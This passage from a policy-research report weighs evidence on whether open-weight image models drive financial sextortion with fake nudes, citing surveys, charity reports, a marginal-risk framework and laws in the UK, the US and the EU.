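An earlier paper, Ding and Suresh's *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025), states more confidently that over 200 nudification tools build on open-source models. Ding and Suresh took the number from earlier sources and did not test what the tools ran on. They were also referring mainly to face-swap and undressing programs from the late 2010s, which they contrast with Stable Diffusion. The number is reasonable evidence of how many services existed, but poor evidence of what share depended on open image generators.

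The other main source is a lawsuit that the San Francisco City Attorney (2024) filed in August 2024 against the operators of several nudification websites. It alleges that the operators exploited open-source image models. KQED quotes the complaint as saying that older releases and pornographic fine-tuned versions of these models "continue to circulate online" after developers added safeguards to newer releases.

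Accounts conflict on what the city's lawyers knew about particular sites. SFist's *SF City Attorney Sues the Websites That Are Cranking Out AI Deepfake* (2024) reports that deputy city attorney Karun Tilak said Stable Diffusion was used to create several of them. In Legal Reader's account, Tilak said it was unclear which programs the sites used and suggested that Stable Diffusion could be among them. The second version is more cautious and fits better with how little the services disclose. The office again blamed the availability of free open-source models in *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography*, but this is still an allegation rather than a measurement.

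Still, most nudification services probably run on open models, though this is an inference from cost and convenience, and nobody has published a count. Training an image generator from scratch is expensive, and a company that rents out a closed model can refuse sexual requests or cut the service off. An open model is free, and Cui and colleagues note that a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion can nudify a single photo directly. Researchers could test the inference by running the services' output through a detector, but they would face the same problem that Cui and colleagues had with altered photos. Company records or seized servers would be better evidence.

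### How young people found their tools

Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) draws on the same survey as Thorn's sextortion report. Of the 1,200 respondents, 24 (2%) admitted making a deepfake nude of someone else.

Of those 24, who could give more than one answer, 71% had learned about the tool on social media, 53% through a search engine and 25% from a direct link somebody sent them. Seventy per cent had downloaded an app from their device's app store, and the other 30% had not needed to download anything. With so few respondents, the true share who downloaded an app could be anywhere between 50% and 85%.

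The tools these young people named included an open-source face-swap program, an AI art app and ordinary editing software such as Photoshop. So at least one of them may have run an open tool directly, but they usually got tools through app stores and websites. Thorn did not investigate which models the apps relied on, and some may have used open ones.

These respondents described curiosity, sexual interest, revenge on a bully and dares from friends as their motives. Thorn does not list money among the motives, and these were not organised scammers. Thirty per cent had shown the result to people at their school, and about a quarter, perhaps six people, had sent it to the person it depicted. Sending it could have been blackmail or bullying, but Thorn did not report whether any demand came with the picture.

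The survey is therefore weak evidence about what scammers in Lagos or Abidjan use, but better evidence about how much skill the work requires. If a 14-year-old can find a working tool through social media and an app store, a professional extortionist presumably can too, without knowing what an open model is.

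## Whether open models make a difference to extortion

How much open models matter to extortion depends on what an offender would do if nobody had ever released the weights. He might find another service, edit the photo by hand, talk the victim into sending a real nude, or give up.

### The case that open models matter

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and works to remove them, makes the fullest case. Its *Harm without limits* (2026) links AI-made images to blackmail because perpetrators "no longer need to source intimate images from children". The charity has heard from girls whose photos extortionists had altered with AI to make them appear naked. It also found a manual of more than 210 pages on extorting children, which recommended nudification. The manual's author wanted sexual images rather than money.

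IWF calls open-source systems the "tool of choice" for offenders who make child abuse images with AI. With these systems, no company can refuse offenders' requests or report them. IWF says some newer models can produce a convincing likeness from a single picture without extra training, which would be impractical for a scammer with hundreds of targets. IWF withholds the models' names, so it is unclear whether they are open.

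The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecoms policy, published a report on open weights in July 2024. In the part titled *Societal Risks and Well-Being*, it argues that open models and the nudification apps built on them let people create fakes of a chosen person at little or no cost. The people depicted have often never shared a nude online. Thorn told NTIA that offenders were using the technology to "scale their sexual extortion efforts".

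Of every 50 people the Lagos scammer followed, about five would chat with him, and he could threaten only those who then sent a nude. With fakes he could threaten all 50, provided that each had a usable photo online and saw his message. Even if all five had sent real nudes, more people would pay him with fakes as long as a fake was more than a tenth as likely as a real picture to get a payment. The calculation is the same whichever software makes the fakes.

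Concern about open models predates most of the evidence. In June 2023, researchers at Stanford University and Thorn published Stanford Internet Observatory's *Generative ML and CSAM*, which predicted that fake sexual images indistinguishable from photographs would soon become common because of advances among open-source developers. The paper is about the production of child abuse material, but its announcement, *New report finds generative machine learning exacerbates online sexual exploitation*, mentions extortion as one existing use of fake explicit images, without estimating how common it was.

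### The case that they add little

The opposite view, that open models make little difference to extortion, has no comparable advocate, but a good deal of evidence supports it. Offenders still obtain real images easily. IWF's *Children in UK report online sextortion attempts in record numbers* (2026) counts 394 reports in 2025 from children who had been blackmailed after sending sexual images, 34% more than in 2024. That count covers only children who had sent images, so it can't show how many others were threatened with fakes. At least up to 2023, offenders who did fabricate an image mostly passed off a picture of somebody else as the victim, which takes no AI.

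Scammers have little financial reason to prefer an open model to a website. Researchers who audited nudification websites found prices as low as six cents an image. At that price, fakes of 50 people would cost $3, while the Canadian boy's first payment was $500. A scammer who runs his own model saves the $3 but needs a suitable computer and time to learn the software. Image models also don't help him reach victims or move the money, which are hard parts of the crime with any kind of picture.

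IWF's evidence about the "tool of choice" also comes largely from a different group of offenders. In 2025, girls appeared in 97% of the AI-generated images in which IWF recorded the child's sex. By contrast, IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s* says that 95% of the 2026 sextortion reports to its helpline involved boys. People who trade abuse images on hidden forums want to stay anonymous, and IWF found that some forums ban members who use cloud services for this purpose, because a company could trace them. A financial scammer already leaves a trail of chat accounts and payment details, so a record at an image website probably worries him less.

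The weak point of this case is its reliance on hosted services. Scammers can use nudification websites without downloading a model themselves, but most of these websites probably run on open models. Without open weights, they might not exist or might charge more.

### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a method for settling such arguments. An analyst first describes the threat, then the risk and defences that exist without open models. The analyst next presents the evidence that open models add risk beyond closed models and older technology, assesses how easily new defences could offset that added risk, and states the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues found the analysis incomplete in six of the seven misuse studies they examined, but they did not take this as proof that the risk was low.

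They concluded that open models pose "considerable marginal risk" for digitally altered intimate images. Users can fine-tune an open model to depict a specific person, and once somebody shares the fine-tuned model, non-experts find it much easier to use than Photoshop. Users can also easily get around an open model's restrictions.

This conclusion is about sexual deepfakes in general. Kapoor and colleagues describe typical offenders as making images of people they know or of public figures, which doesn't fit a scammer who contacts strangers abroad. He gains little from fine-tuning a model on one person but does benefit from tools that are easy to use.

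They mention extortion when describing the risk that exists without open models, along with Photoshop, face swaps and a Telegram bot that people had used by 2020 to make more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. They cite two sources for extortion. One dates from 2021 and supports the point. The other is the Reuters story on the FBI notice of June 2023, ten months after the release of Stable Diffusion, so it can't show what happened before open image generators.

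NTIA adopted the same definition of marginal risk. It concluded that open models increase the risk from intimate images and child abuse images relative to both closed models and existing technology, because they let people produce so much material so quickly. Large numbers of images can overwhelm moderators and police. But an extortionist needs only one convincing picture per target and sends it privately, so the argument about volume is weaker for extortion. NTIA also acknowledged that marginal risk is hard to estimate precisely.

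Despite these concerns, NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the government not to restrict the wide availability of model weights. The recommendation covered far more than intimate images. The report was about models larger than any open image generator of the time, and NTIA discussed image generators to extrapolate from smaller models already in use.

For financial sextortion, the marginal contribution is roughly the product of three shares:

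- the share of cases that involve an edited or AI-made image
- the share of those cases in which the image depends on an open model
- the share of the cases that remain which would not have happened by other means.

Researchers have estimated only the first share, the proportion of cases that involve deepfakes. The high estimate from tipline data up to August 2023 was 5.5%, for sextortion of all kinds. If that was right, open models accounted for at most 5.5% of cases, even on the extreme assumption that every deepfake depended on one and no offender had an alternative. That upper limit is probably higher now. If, for illustration, the three shares were 20%, 75% and 25%, open models would be responsible for 3.75% of cases (0.20 × 0.75 × 0.25). The last share affects the result as much as the first, and it is the hardest to observe because it depends on what offenders would have done without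 these models.

### The timing of the rise

Financial sextortion began to rise in early 2022, before Stability AI released Stable Diffusion that August, so open image generators can't have started the rise. They didn't introduce fabricated images to the crime either, as the Canadian alert of 2021 shows.

Open models may still have contributed later. The FBI's "uptick" of April 2023 came eight months after the August 2022 release. That could reflect the gradual spread of the new tools, but also growing public awareness of deepfakes. A better test would compare the share of cases involving deepfakes before and after the release. Thorn and NCMEC's tipline study covers both periods, but its published figures do not separate deepfakes from hand-edited photos.

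British reports of suspected fakes have increased recently. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) counts 420 reports in the first half of 2026 in which a child believed at least some of the imagery was fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. These reports cover every kind of editing, and many may be unrelated to extortion. Open models and nudification websites had both been available for years by then, so the increase doesn't favour one explanation over the other.

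The timing seems to fit the open-model explanation better for video. According to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, its analysts recorded 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024, and far more open video models became available during 2025. IWF cautions that the totals partly depend on where its analysts look. The figures also cover abuse material in general, and most financial blackmail probably doesn't require a video.

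### What scammers discuss and buy

Evidence from scammers would be more useful than dates. In October 2026, Open Measures' *‘Yahoo Boys’ Telegram Channels Adopt AI Tools and New Tactics* reported on four Telegram channels linked to the West African networks that the Lagos scammer belonged to. The company, which makes software for monitoring online platforms, selected them from channels with "yahoo" in their names. Its search returned 6,629 posts from the four channels in 2026, not necessarily all about AI.

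The channels' users discussed generative AI models, face-swapping software and voice cloning, and some group leaders sold "VIP classes" and "AI tools packages". So there is demand for AI among these scammers, and beginners can buy the tools without having to search for them. But Open Measures' summary of its findings connects the tools with romance and impersonation scams. It mentions sextortion separately, as a crime the networks have expanded into, and doesn't mention fabricated nudes. It also doesn't distinguish open models from hosted services, and "generative AI models" could mean either.

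Open Measures acknowledges that this is a partial view. Four public channels cannot represent a trade that also goes on in private chats, and people who sell AI lessons have a reason to exaggerate AI's usefulness. The findings are decent evidence that the scammers are interested in AI, but they provide little support for the claim that open image models drive their blackmail.

Other evidence on scammers' tools is mixed. *Deceptive by Design* (2026), a study by C4ADS, a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that workers in scam compounds rely on technology from obscure companies, which often advertise on Telegram. This suggests a preference for ready-made products, although the study covers scams in general. However, *Yahoo Boy Reveals His Deepfake AI Scam Secrets*, a Frank on Fraud blog post about fake video calls in romance scams, describes tutorials that teach scammers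 to run face-swap software on their own computers, including advice on buying powerful enough laptops. If accurate, it shows that some Yahoo Boys will go to the trouble of running such software when a scam pays well enough.

### Closed systems as a substitute

Withholding weights would make little difference if closed systems made fake nudes as readily as open ones, and they sometimes have. NTIA notes that a closed model produced the sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024, after users got around its safety features. At the end of 2025, xAI's Grok produced thousands of sexualised images of real people. Neither incident was a case of extortion, but extortionists can use a tool that makes such images.

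Closed systems are a less dependable substitute for open models, because the company can fix a weakness or close an account. NTIA says that most abusive images of this kind still come from open models. If scammers had only closed systems, the size of the setback would depend on how strict the least careful provider is and how long its lapses last. A scammer doesn't need permanent access, since a few weeks could be enough to make pictures of several hundred people. Interruptions would be a bigger problem for a business that sells nudification to the public.

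### Laws and other controls

The main proposals act at different points in the crime, and each works only under certain conditions.

| Measure | When it would reduce extortion | Effect on a model already downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Removing model variants from sharing sites | Offenders, or the services they use, still need to obtain specialised variants | None |
| Filtering training data | Offenders move to newer models, and nobody restores the missing ability | None |
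| Banning nudification services | Offenders rely on services rather than their own software | Private use continues, but offering it as a service becomes illegal |
| Criminalising abusive image generators | Police can find the people who make or keep them | Possession can be a crime |
| Takedown duties | Fast removal makes the threat less frightening | None, though they cover the images it produces |
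| Blocking nudity in messages | Victims would otherwise send real images | None |
| Payment controls | Scammers struggle to find another way to collect | None, but they apply whatever made the image |

Kapoor and colleagues think it isn't feasible to stop the spread of general-purpose models, many of which run on an ordinary laptop or phone. They think a crackdown on variants made for intimate images is feasible and justified. This would probably help celebrities more than the usual victims of sextortion.

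The case for filtering child abuse images out of training data is stronger than the limited effect of filtering on blackmail might suggest. *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023) discusses Stanford's discovery of more than 1,000 verified abuse images in a dataset used to train systems such as Stable Diffusion 1.5. Developers can keep such images out of the training data for future models, but as Kapoor and colleagues point out, people will go on misusing the models already released.

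England and Wales have some of the broadest laws. Mai and colleagues explain that sharing an intimate image without consent, or threatening to, is a crime there whether the image is real or synthetic. The law therefore already covers the blackmailer's threat. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 added offences for generators of child abuse images and of intimate images of adults. It also lets the government authorise organisations to test whether AI systems can produce such material, but this provision was not yet in operation when Mai and colleagues wrote in November 2026.

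The law on child abuse image generators can be read broadly or narrowly. YJLC's *AI Child Sexual Abuse Material*, from a British youth justice legal centre, described a ban on possessing models that "can create" such material, due to take effect on 29 June 2026. Mai and colleagues read the ban as covering only programs made with the intention of creating abuse images. On their reading, it is an offence to keep a variant of Stable Diffusion built for abuse, but not an ordinary copy. Banning possession is the most direct way for the law to reach a downloaded file, but police still have to find the file, and a scammer in Lagos is outside their jurisdiction.

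The US federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images, including AI-made ones, without consent, or to threaten to publish them for extortion. It does not criminalize creating or possessing them. Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. During most blackmail, the offender has not posted anything, so there is nothing to remove. A victim who knows that platforms must remove the image might find the threat less frightening, but a whole school could see it within 48 hours.

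Some states also regulate the tools. Mai and colleagues report that Tennessee bans tools designed to create child abuse material, and that a Texas law covers AI systems developed with the sole intent of producing it and extends to intimate images of adults. Minnesota prohibits anyone who controls a website, software or other service from letting users nudify an identifiable person. The Minnesota law exempts services that require substantial technical or artistic skill from the user, so it clearly covers one-click websites but may not cover a general-purpose model that takes expertise to adapt.

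In March 2026, the European Union was negotiating a directive that could criminalise models designed to produce child abuse images. In October, the IWF was still urging the EU to act.

A ban on services could make open models more important. Open Measures' *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn* reports that some users are learning to make sexual deepfakes privately as the legal consequences of sharing them grow. If websites closed, the more determined scammers might also learn to make their own, and open models would account for a larger share of a smaller number of fakes. The ban could still be worthwhile because many offenders would not make the effort.

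Some controls don't depend on which tool made the image. The UK regulator Ofcom is requiring more sites to use hash matching, which compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, according to IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*. A new fake won't be on the list at first, but British children can report an image to IWF's helpline before anyone posts it, and the charity can work to block it if it meets the legal threshold.

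IWF also wants teenagers' phones to block nudity. That could prevent many of the usual cases, in which a boy sends a real picture, but it would not stop an offender from altering a profile photo. If blocking became widespread, fabricated images would be more attractive to scammers. AP's *As teen sextortion surges* (2026) reports that technology companies' recent changes have not stopped the surge, and that some have made young people more vulnerable.

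Payment controls would work equally well against real and fake images, because every financial sextortionist has to collect money. A gift-card seller or payment app that delayed suspicious transfers would give a frightened teenager time to tell someone. These transfers are hard to recognise, because a single payment of a few hundred dollars, or of the $9 that one Canadian victim had in the bank, looks much like any other.
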